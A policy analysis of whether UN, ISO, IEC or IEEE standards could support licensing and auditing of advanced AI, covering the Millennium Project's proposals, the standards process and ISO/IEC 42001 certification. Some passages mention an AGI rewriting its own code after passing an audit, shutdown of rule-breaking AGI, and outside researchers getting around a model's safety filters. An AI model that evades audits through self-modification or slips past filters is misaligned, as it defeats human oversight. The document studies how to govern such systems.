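# Licensing and Auditing Advanced AI: Could UN, ISO or IEEE Standards Serve as a Basis?

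## The proposal and the bodies it names

Governments have long used licensing and auditing to control products and activities that can do serious harm. A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. An audit is an examination of evidence against criteria set in advance. Airlines and nuclear power stations are subject to both. Researchers, companies and politicians have argued for several years about whether the most capable AI systems should be too, and if so, who would write the criteria. The bodies that already write technical standards for other industries are obvious candidates.

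*International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) contains a short version of that idea. It is the first report of a three-phase study by The Millennium Project, a non-profit futures-research organisation that works through a worldwide network of local groups called nodes. The report covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems at least as well as people can. An appendix lists seven possible models for governing AGI. The fifth is "UN, ISO and/or IEEE standards used for auditing and licensing". The entry adds only that licensing would affect purchases and have an impact, but that the scheme needs an international agreement or treaty that all countries ratify.

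Jerome Glenn, the project's chief executive, had written the list earlier the same year for the European Commission, and *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023) uses almost the same words. In the Phase 1 report, the list follows the questions that the project put to 55 AGI experts and is titled an "initial sample" of models. So it records what Glenn thought worth discussing at the outset, not what the experts concluded.

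The entry makes three separate claims:

- Standards from these bodies can serve as the basis for audits and licences.
- Licensing would change what people buy.
- The scheme needs every country to ratify.

Glenn offered no evidence for these claims in the entry, which is part of a list of two-line sketches. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others. For example, licensing might well influence buyers in one large market without a treaty, and a treaty that every country joined would achieve little if auditors had no standard that measured the right thing.

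Elsewhere in the paper, Glenn described a scenario in which working groups from IEEE, the OECD, UNESCO, the leading companies and others define the standards and metrics for AGI audits, then draft a treaty under the UN's convening power. The treaty authorises Interpol to freeze an unlicensed AGI, or one that has failed its audit and is still running. Glenn also assumed that a licence would require an audit, and that the audit would have to run continuously because an AGI could rewrite its code after passing.

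This background helps explain the demand for universal ratification. Glenn set three conditions for any system of AGI governance: it should keep up with the technology, be enforceable globally, and be in place before AGI exists. If one country stays outside, a developer can build there without the safeguards. But Glenn also estimated that a treaty might take ten, twenty or more years to create and ratify, while some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty. Waiting for every country to ratify therefore makes the scheme more likely to arrive too late. Glenn wrote that meeting all three conditions seems impossible, but that governments have to try anyway.

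When Glenn wrote his paper, ISO and IEC already had a joint subcommittee on AI, and he was a voting member of an IEEE working group on AI governance. He reported that both groups covered only narrow AI, his term for systems with a limited purpose. By his account, then, the standards needed to support an AGI licence did not yet exist.

### Who the four bodies are

Glenn's "and/or" joins organisations with very different legal standing. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a private association under Swiss law, based in Geneva. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some are government agencies and others, such as the American National Standards Institute, are private. No treaty created ISO, and it cannot compel anyone to follow its standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also in Geneva, has the same kind of standing and covers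 electrical and electronic technology. The two publish many of their AI standards jointly, under the prefix ISO/IEC. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association incorporated in New York, and its members are individual engineers and scientists. The UN was created by a treaty, its Charter, and its 193 members are states. It can host negotiations on further treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, but most resolutions of its General Assembly are only recommendations to governments.

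"UN standard" is a loose term for technical rules issued by various UN agencies and commissions, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The legal force of these rules varies.

National governments, and in some fields the European Union, grant companies licences to put products on the market, but none of the four bodies does. A developer therefore has to follow a document from ISO, IEC or IEEE only when a law or a contract requires it.

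### Standard, audit, certification, accreditation and licence

People in AI policy often use these words as if they were interchangeable. A passenger lift is a good way to keep them apart.

A *standard* is a published document in which a recognised body sets requirements or methods. A lift standard specifies, for example, how the safety gear must act if the car moves too fast and how hard the doors may press on a person standing between them. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. An *audit* is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria. An auditor compares the manufacturer's calculations, test records and working procedures with the standard and reports whether they meet it. An engineer would more likely call a check on one installed lift an inspection. Testing, inspection, audit and certification are all forms of conformity assessment.

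*Certification* is a written statement by an independent third party that the lift, or the firm that makes it, meets the standard. The manufacturer usually pays for certification, so buyers have reason to ask who checks the certifier. In *accreditation*, a recognised body, often a national one, formally confirms that the certifier is competent.

A *licence* comes from a public authority. In many cities, a new lift may not carry passengers until the authority has issued an operating permit, even if it has been certified. The authority can refuse the permit, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. The authority, not the certifier, decides whether to accept the certificate as its main evidence. Glenn's model depends on something similar happening with AI.

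### The survey of 2023

In its second phase, the project asked a broader panel about AGI governance. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports this "real-time Delphi", an online questionnaire in which participants read one another's comments and can revise their answers until the deadline. The questionnaire ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Some 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and about two thirds of them answered at least one question.

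The first question was about design features for a UN agency that would certify national licensing of non-military AGI. Participants scored each feature, and the project published the share who gave it a nine or a ten. The ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules had the highest share, at 70%. Compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI had 57%, and national licensing procedures had 39%. Continuous auditing through software inside the AGI, which Glenn had thought unavoidable, had the lowest share, at 29%.

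The question behind the 39% took a UN agency and national licences for granted and asked only what the design should include. A participant who rejected the whole arrangement had no direct way to record that in the scores, so the 39% is not an overall judgement on licensing. The item's wording, "National AGI licensing procedures (trust label)", is also ambiguous. A trust label is something a buyer looks at, much closer to a certificate than to a licence, so some people may have scored the licence and others the label.

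Participants also rated five models of global governance:

| Model | Share rating its effectiveness high or very high |
|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs, working with a system of narrow AIs | 51% |
| UN AGI agency in the lead, with some functions at ITU, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme | 47% |
| Decentralised emergence of an AGI that no one owns | 45% |
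| The most powerful AI chips in a limited number of centres under international supervision | 42% |
| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

The standards-based model was not among the five, so the survey did not rate it. The project still recommended parts of it. It said governments should base AGI licences on independent audits and ensure that AI systems align with established values, and it named ISO and IEEE, alongside UNESCO and the OECD, as sources of those values. This gives ISO and IEEE a more limited role than the 2023 list did, because values are much vaguer than the requirements an auditor needs.

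These percentages deserve little weight. The project recruited participants through its own nodes and other contacts, and participants chose whether to sign in and which questions to answer, so the results can't show what share of AGI experts, let alone governments, holds a given view. Participants could also read each other's comments before scoring, so their answers were not independent. Even a random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, which is more than the gap between any two neighbouring rows of the table. The panel also showed no clear consensus, since it gave a UN agency 47% and an AGI without an owner 45%.

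By comparison, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts from AGI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 replied. The group was smaller and also hand-picked, but readers can calculate the response rate (55%) and ask who is missing.

A self-selected panel is better at turning up ideas and objections, and here the written comments are more useful than the scores because a comment's merit depends on its argument, not on how its author joined the panel. One participant thought that software for governing AGI should be voluntary, because bad actors would bypass it even if the law required it. Another argued that trade blocs and military alliances have far more leverage over commercial and military research than nation states do. If that is right, the demand for ratification by every country may be directed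 at the wrong bodies.

### The expert panel of 2025

In 2024 the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly called for a panel of AGI experts, chaired by Glenn. Its nine members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their report came out on 28 May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The panel asked for a General Assembly session on AGI to consider an observatory to track progress, an international system of best practices and certification, a UN framework convention, and a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible.

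The panel's section on certification is a single sentence about the need for robust governance structures, which also appears in the report's statement of purpose. The panel named no certifier and no standard. The section has the same content in the English text that dw2 (2025) reproduced in *Governance of the transition to AGI* and in the Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), so a translation error does not explain the lack of detail. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a later set of slides for the Council, describes a system that would certify the security, development and use of AGI, and would verify alignment with human values and "controlled and non-deceptive behavior". An auditor might at least try to check these, but Glenn still did not specify who would do so or against which document.

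The framework convention comes closer to the 2023 proposal. A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared aims and procedures and leaves the details to later protocols. The panel wanted this one to define tiers of risk, with an international response in proportion to each, ranging from standard-setting and licensing regimes to joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare, Dimowo and colleagues, 2024), which the panel cited, sketches how such tiers could work. Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated regulation, higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards, and very high-risk AI would face tighter limits. The scheme keeps Glenn's link between standards and licences but applies it only above a certain level of risk.

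The Council consists of former presidents of the General Assembly, who do not speak for the Assembly or its member states. Its chairman appointed the panel, and the Council members who met in Bratislava in April 2025 asked him to send the finished report to the Assembly's current president, as United Nations' *Bratislava Declaration of the Council of Presidents* (2025) records. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* overstated the panel's standing by attributing its warning to "the United Nations". In the Bratislava declaration, the Council was still hoping for permanent observer status at the Assembly. Three countries had proposed that status at the Assembly's 64th session but then withdrew the draft. According to the summary in United Nations' *Observer status in the General Assembly for the Council of Presidents*, some delegations had objected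 that the Council is not an intergovernmental organisation.

A year after the report came out, governments had not taken up its main requests. Glenn's slides from May 2026 still listed the special session as a point for discussion, along with a plan for a committee of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, to write model legislation for national AGI licensing. He also relayed an assessment from Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, that the panel had no working group on AGI and that most of its members worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power.

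## How international standards are written and what they cover in advanced AI

ISO and IEC write most of their AI standards in one committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), created in 2018. National standards bodies that join as participating members must vote on drafts, while observers follow the work and can comment. By September 2025 the committee had 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 individual experts, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). If ISO and IEC ever publish the kind of AGI standard that Glenn's proposal needs, SC 42 will probably write it.

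### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their joint Directives. A document goes through up to seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee studies a topic that may not be ready for a standard | A formal proposal within 24 months, or the item lapses |
| Proposal | National bodies vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks | Two thirds of the participating members that vote, plus experts from at least five of those in favour |
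| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | Consensus on the technical content (the chair can skip this stage) |
| Enquiry | All full ISO members may vote and comment | Two thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text over two months | The same two thresholds |
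| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | |

The one-quarter limit makes the enquiry vote harder to win than the two-thirds rule alone would. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, 33 votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but 13 votes against would still defeat the draft. Votes from countries that took no part in the drafting also count towards the quarter, as ISO explains in its guide to voting. A defeated draft goes back to the committee for revision. A fairly small group of countries can therefore delay a strict safety limit, and drafters have a reason to soften anything that a dozen or so delegations dislike.

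Individual experts draft international standards, and countries vote on them. In the usual process, as described by BIS, India's standards body, experts registered in a working group help write the working draft. From the committee stage on, each country responds through a national "mirror committee", which collects opinions at home and settles on a position. Countries sometimes disagree openly. At SC 42's meeting in October 2024, Germany and the United Kingdom objected to a resolution on one proposed project, and Australia and Brazil abstained (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

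Committees put each project on a track of 18, 24 or 36 months. If a project has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, ISO and IEC cancel it automatically, though the committee can ask for a single extension of up to a year. The important AI standards have used most of that time, based on the starting dates in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42 approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, in October 2020, and the standard came out 38 months later. ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, took 37 months from the decision to hold a ballot. ISO/IEC 42006, with rules for the bodies that audit AI management systems, took about 32 months. These figures leave out the earliest work, such as the advisory group on a management standard that SC 42 set up in October 2019, a year before the project began.

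Projects also fall behind schedule. Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, listed two standards that were moving to 36-month tracks, one from 24 months and the other, on AI that nudges people towards certain choices, from 18 months.

### IEEE, ITU and the rest of the UN

Countries have no vote at the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). Under its *Standards Board Bylaws*, the participants in a working group are individuals or entities, such as companies. A ballot group votes on the finished draft. According to IEEE SA, the group must be balanced so that no single type of interest dominates, and at least 75% of its members must return a vote. The draft passes if at least 75% of those voting yes or no approve. A government that based a licence on an IEEE standard would therefore be adopting a text it had no vote on. That may not matter for a domestic law, but it could make other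 states less willing to accept the standard in a treaty negotiation.

ITU is a UN agency whose members are states, though companies can join its technical work. It publishes "recommendations", which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. A purely technical recommendation can pass quickly if nobody raises a substantive comment during a four-week last call, but one with policy or regulatory implications needs the member states' agreement. ITU's work on AI has mostly concerned the use of AI in telecommunications networks. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* reported that ITU, ISO and IEC also adopted four guiding principles in the Seoul Statement for bringing ethical considerations into their standards. These principles are too broad for an auditor to test a model against.

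Some UN bodies write rules with more legal force. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, adopts standards under a treaty, and a state that does not follow one must notify the organisation of the difference. The UN's vehicle regulations are also made under a treaty. Governments have given no UN body a comparable mandate for frontier models, general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

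The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, but neither has the power to write or adopt technical standards, inspect companies or grant licences. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, has 40 members serving in a personal capacity. (It is separate from the panel that Glenn chaired.) Its job is to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum where governments and other participants exchange views. Both deal only with non-military AI. At most, the panel could help governments agree on which risks need a standard, and governments could use the Dialogue to ask for one.

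### Why a licence needs a pass mark

Even a standard with wide international support may be the wrong kind for licensing. A *performance standard* sets a result a product must achieve, such as the maximum force with which a lift door may close. A *process standard* sets out how an organisation should work, for example by keeping records of every design change. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 31000 (on risk management in general) and ISO/IEC 23894 (on risk management for AI) are all process standards.

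A licensing authority has to be able to refuse a licence and defend the refusal, possibly in court, and the applicant needs to know what would have changed the decision. Both are much easier with a criterion that a product can clearly pass or fail. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aviation, where the accepted limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Nobody can test this directly, because a single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach that many hours, but engineers can calculate failure rates for the parts and an authority can compare the result with the limit.

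A company can fail a process standard too, for example if an auditor finds that it has no procedure for identifying risks. But a company with an excellent procedure may still build a dangerous model. ISO 31000 also lets each organisation set its own risk criteria, which it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Two developers could both follow the standard while one accepted ten times as much risk as the other, and the authority would have no grounds in the standard for treating them differently.

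The pass mark can be a rule rather than a number, but somebody has to set it. For example, the rule could be that a model must not give a novice working instructions for making a nerve agent, provided that testers agree on how to check this.

Some AI companies have written frontier safety frameworks, policies in which they name dangerous capabilities and state what they will do if a model acquires them. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards, including one for medical devices. In some respects the frameworks would be more useful to a licensing authority than the standards. Meta, for example, linked its risk thresholds to three possible decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. Some frameworks also provided for incident reports and testing by outsiders,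 which the general risk standards rarely or never cover.

The thresholds were the weak point. Most described a catastrophic scenario in words, and the companies rarely explained why they had set the threshold there. The companies also relied heavily on tests of what a model can do, without showing how the results translate into the likelihood and severity of real-world harm. Ziosi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether a given level represented the same amount of risk across different dangers. OpenAI limited its framework to risks that met several conditions, including that they could be measured. A company may find that practical, but a public authority might reasonably want more caution about a risk that nobody can measure yet.

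Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two traditions. Established risk standards would give an auditor much more to check, because they would require a company to justify its thresholds, state its uncertainties, provide enough staff and money, and assess the risk that remains after its safeguards are in place. Basic terms would still need some care, because the standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. The medical-device standard defines it as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, which is much closer to the purpose of a licence.

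Combining the documents wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. That is a political decision, and a committee of technical experts has no special authority to make it. Standards bodies can help more with measuring risk.

### What exists for frontier models

As of September 2025, SC 42 had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more. Its business plan mentions AGI only once, where the working group on computational approaches lists a "potential AGI related topic" for five or more years ahead.

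No title in the committee's catalogue named frontier models when ISO listed its projects in June 2026. Some of the projects would still be relevant to an audit:

- guidance on addressing risks in generative AI, at the committee stage;
- a document on red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, at an early stage;
- a common set of data for reporting AI incidents, also at an early stage;
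- a framework for designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, at the enquiry stage.

The committee was also drafting ISO/IEC 42119-8, on assessing the quality of systems that generate text. A general document can apply to a frontier model without naming one, so the titles alone don't rule out that some of these documents will be usable. But much of this work is guidance, which contains no requirements for an auditor to report against. The catalogue also omits preliminary items, so a study of AI safety at that stage would not appear in it. Such a study would also have no agreed requirements for an auditor to use.

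The committee's basic documents are far behind the technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but in June 2026 SC 42 was still working on amendments to add generative AI to its standard vocabulary and its framework for machine-learning systems. It had moved the framework amendment to a 36-month track in April 2024, with publication due in October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

One proposal dealt with large language models directly. ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025), numbered 26200, would have covered testing methods, performance criteria, risk management and security. Voting closed on 9 December 2025, and on 27 January 2026 ISO/IEC listed the proposal as a preliminary item again, without giving a reason. Under the Directives, a proposal can fail because too few members approve it or because too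 few of them commit experts, and either could explain the change. The sponsors may also have wanted more time to develop it.

Even if it had passed, the standard would have been little use for licensing frontier models. It focuses on open language models and excludes proprietary ones, which leaves out the main products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. IEEE has its own project, P3419, to set criteria for evaluating large language models.

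The most relevant new project is INCITS 594202x, a US framework for managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI. On 16 June 2026, ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write it, in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). INCITS is an ANSI-accredited US developer of information technology standards. The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems, and ANSI gave cybersecurity and biological threats as examples of the dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports the project.

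This project is much closer to what Glenn's proposal needs than anything in SC 42's catalogue. But the title describes a framework for managing risk, which suggests a process standard, and ANSI did not mention any pass-or-fail limit for models. It is also a national project. To become an international standard, it would have to go through ISO and IEC, where the United States has one vote.

### Speed, detail and industry influence

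In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case for using international standards. He argued that they could spread good safety practices across borders and help build trust between states and between developers. He warned that existing standards bodies were mainly concerned with market efficiency and ethics and might neglect safety in research. He urged AI researchers to get involved.

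A later paper, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), is more cautious. It draws on interviews with 50 people who write or use AI standards, or who work for competing institutions, and uses bias in language models as a case study. It concludes that ISO, IEC and ITU should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, where people already broadly agree on what to do, and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to faster organisations. A licence for frontier models would need answers to those leading-edge questions.

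The most obvious problem is speed. Interviewees thought that even an 18-month track was too slow for much of AI, and that wider participation had slowed things further because newcomers reopened points on which the group had nearly agreed. ISO and IEC have shortcuts. A committee can publish a working draft early as a technical specification, an outside organisation can submit a specification it has already written, and an existing standard can go straight to the enquiry vote. These save drafting time, but the voting still takes months. Roberts and Ziosi also warn that a shortcut means less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get the text they want. For example, if the United States submitted the finished INCITS 594202x on a fast track, other countries would have their first formal say on a text that American industry had helped to write.

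Standards for advanced AI are criticized as too abstract because nobody can yet write lasting tests for a frontier model. A standard for shipping containers, by contrast, can give the dimensions and strength requirements, and a manufacturer needs little else. Roberts and Ziosi therefore separate standards, which give general rules and procedures, from technical specifications, which contain the details and change more often. They suggest that industry consortia and government AI safety institutes write the specifications in partnership with the standards bodies.

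MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports that two ISO/IEC standards on testing AI now refer to its benchmarks. But the standards cite them only as examples, so an auditor could follow either standard without using them. Roberts and Ziosi found that links with the safety institutes, which develop methods for testing the most capable models, still appeared weak.

Bias may also be an unusually hard case, because people disagree about what fairness means and national laws differ. One interviewee said that a fairness test used in the United States would be illegal to apply in the United Kingdom. Conflicting values might be a smaller problem for the gravest risks. Governments are less likely to disagree, for example, about whether an AI system should help someone make a pathogen. But the open committee process would suit those risks less well, because a good test for that ability may contain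 information too dangerous to publish, and anyone can buy an ISO standard.

The interviews partly support the objection about industry influence. Large technology companies pay people to work on standards full time, while civil society groups struggle to spare five hours a week. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Some interviewees said that multinational companies place experts on several national committees, which weakens the protection that one vote per country is meant to give. But the companies involved were mostly established ones. Interviewees described several advanced AI developers, including OpenAI, as largely absent, so SC 42 also lacked many of the people who knew most about frontier models.

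Those developers have preferred to work through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum told NIST, the US government's standards institute, that testing under frontier safety frameworks differs significantly from testing for other kinds of AI, partly because it depends on much more detailed analysis of how someone might cause harm. This is probably right, and it is a good reason to include the developers in writing standards, but not to let them set the limits for their own products. Safety institutes could balance the developers' influence because they employ technical experts who have no model to sell, although they often depend on the developers for early access to models.

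The most promising reply to all three objections is to separate the test method from the threshold. Laboratories measure lead in drinking water with standard methods that change slowly, while governments set the legal limit and can tighten it without changing the method. For AI, a standard could say how to choose testers, how hard they must try to draw out a dangerous capability and how to report uncertainty. A public authority would set the thresholds and revise them as often as it liked. ISO's slowness would matter less, and industry would not make the most commercially sensitive decision.

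Standardizing test methods works only if the methods stay valid for longer than the standard takes to write. Chemists have measured lead for well over a century, but researchers are still working out how to test frontier models, and a technique that works on one generation may miss something in the next. If SC 42 began a new standard on such methods in early 2027 and took as long as it did on ISO/IEC 42001, auditors would have it in spring 2030.

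## What a certificate to an ISO or IEEE standard proves

Independent firms already audit companies and certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Several of the largest AI developers have a certificate. A government that wanted to base a licence on an existing ISO standard would probably start with this one.

The certificate is good evidence that a company has a system for managing AI, but much weaker evidence that any particular model is safe.

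### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same template as ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text without changes. The clauses apply to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a frontier developer and a hospital with one scheduling tool would work from the same document.

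Under clause 4, on context, the organisation works out its role (for example, whether it develops AI or only uses it), identifies the people its AI affects, and decides which of its activities the management system will cover. This scope can be one part of a company, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part, not necessarily the chief executive. Under clause 5, on leadership, top management has to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and make named people responsible.

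Clause 6, on planning, matters most for safety. The organisation writes its own risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses what could go wrong for itself, individuals and society, and how likely this is. An impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The organisation then chooses measures, called controls, to reduce the risks. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

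The remaining clauses keep the system running by requiring competent staff and good records (clause 7), new assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes (clause 8), internal audits and management reviews (clause 9), and correction of failures and their causes (clause 10).

Annex A adds 38 reference controls in nine areas:

| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
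| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data and computing power a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess the effects on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Make sure requirements are met before deployment |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Use systems as intended |
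| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

Companies do not have to use all 38 controls. Each company writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies the ones it leaves out. It can also design its own controls. Most controls also let the company decide the specifics. The verification control, for instance, requires a company to define its tests and the criteria for using them, but does not specify a test or a passing score. In *ISO/IEC 42001*, Google Cloud tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

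*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Auditdata (2026), a Copenhagen software company, has published a typical one. The auditors' last day on site was 2 April 2026, the certifier made its decision a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027. The certificate refers to a particular version of the statement of applicability, so readers also need that document to see which controls the auditors looked at. Under the certificate's terms, the company may not use it to label its products.

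### Who checks the certifier

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman Compliance, a private certification body, had certified its AI management system. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US body, accredits Schellman. According to DQS, another certifier, ANAB belonged to the International Accreditation Forum. The forum's members evaluated one another and agreed to recognise one another's accreditations. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has since taken over this work. A buyer in Japan who has never heard of Schellman therefore has some reason to trust its certificate.

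Certifiers can have more than one accreditor. The British certifier BSI is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by ANAB and by the British and Dutch national accreditation bodies (BSI, 2026). But an accreditor checks only whether a certifier audits properly, and neither it nor any body above it tests the AI company's models.

The general rules for certifiers are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 has added rules for AI since July 2025. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of them side by side. Under the general rules, a certifier may not sell management consultancy or carry out internal audits for its clients. If it has done a client's internal audits, the usual remedy is to wait two years before certifying that client. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from advising clients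 on AI, information security, data protection and risk management systems, and from carrying out internal audits under the name "inspection" or "assessment".

The AI rules also require every auditor to be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, while the team can share out the more specialised technical knowledge. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. But the certifier decides how deep the knowledge has to be and defines the technical field in broad terms such as "natural language processing" or "fraud detection". A team could meet these requirements even if none of its members had ever tested whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

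Certifiers also have to spend enough time on an audit. Judging by the contents list of ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), a binding annex on audit time and a set of worked calculations take up 14 of the standard's 31 pages. This emphasis makes sense because certifiers compete for clients and can most easily cut their prices by sending fewer people for fewer days. Extra days would give auditors more time with the company's records but would not by themselves add a test of the model.

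The earliest certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own two months later. The first auditors therefore worked under the general rules for management systems, without a published international standard for auditing AI management.

### Which developers have certificates

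The certificates of the large developers mostly cover commercial products and cloud services:

- Anthropic's certificate is for its AI management system. Anthropic lists it among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, and deals with consumer products separately.
- Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud.
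- Microsoft has certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, as Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* states. Microsoft has also announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
- AWS named four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers can use models from several developers. It passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.
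- IBM's covers the management system for its open Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

OpenAI is the most notable absence. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists ISO/IEC standards on information security and privacy for its business products, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The page covers security and privacy, so it might not show an AI management certificate even if OpenAI had one.

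A certificate's scope matters a great deal for licensing. A frontier developer may use a new model internally for months before selling access to it, and a certificate limited to a product may not cover that period. Scope also matters to customers. Microsoft tells those who need certification for their own use of Copilot that they can rely on its certificate for Copilot itself, but must have an assessor examine their own controls.

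It is hard to say how many organisations have certificates to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual count, gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, but no figure for ISO/IEC 42001. That standard was only a year old at the end of 2024, so it probably had far fewer certificates.

### A certified developer releases a dangerous model

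Suppose a developer has a certificate that covers its API and is about to release a new model through it. The developer's own tests suggest that, without safeguards, the model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. Its risk criteria (clause 6.1.1) allow a release if filters block at least 95% of harmful requests in testing. The 95% threshold is hypothetical, but the standard would let the developer choose it.

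The developer assesses the risk (6.1.2) and records misuse involving pathogens as foreseeable (6.1.4). It adds the filters, includes them in its statement of applicability, and has the designated manager accept the remaining risk (6.1.3). The filters block 96% of the harmful requests, so the model meets the developer's own requirements for deployment (control A.6.2.5), and the developer releases it.

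A month later, outside researchers publish a way around the filters. The developer patches the weakness, tells its users, looks for the cause and repeats the risk assessment, as clauses 8 and 10 and its incident plan require. At the next surveillance audit, the auditor finds complete records of every step and no nonconformity, meaning no failure to meet a requirement. The certificate remains valid, although for a month people could use the model to do serious harm, and they may find another way to do so.

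ISO/IEC 42001 requires the assessment process to be designed to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so a strict auditor could ask whether the developer's tests were realistic enough to count as valid. If the developer had never tried to get around its own filters, the auditor could reasonably conclude that they were not. But the auditor could not fail the developer because 95% is too low, since the standard sets no threshold.

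The developer would risk having its certificate suspended or withdrawn if it had skipped the assessment, released the model with filters that blocked only 90%, or done nothing after the researchers published their results. Even then, a certifier would normally give it time to correct the problem first. Losing a voluntary certificate would not make it unlawful to keep selling the model.

The outcome would also be different if a government had set the limit. The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which can be legal ones, so a release that broke a legal limit would give the auditor something definite to investigate.

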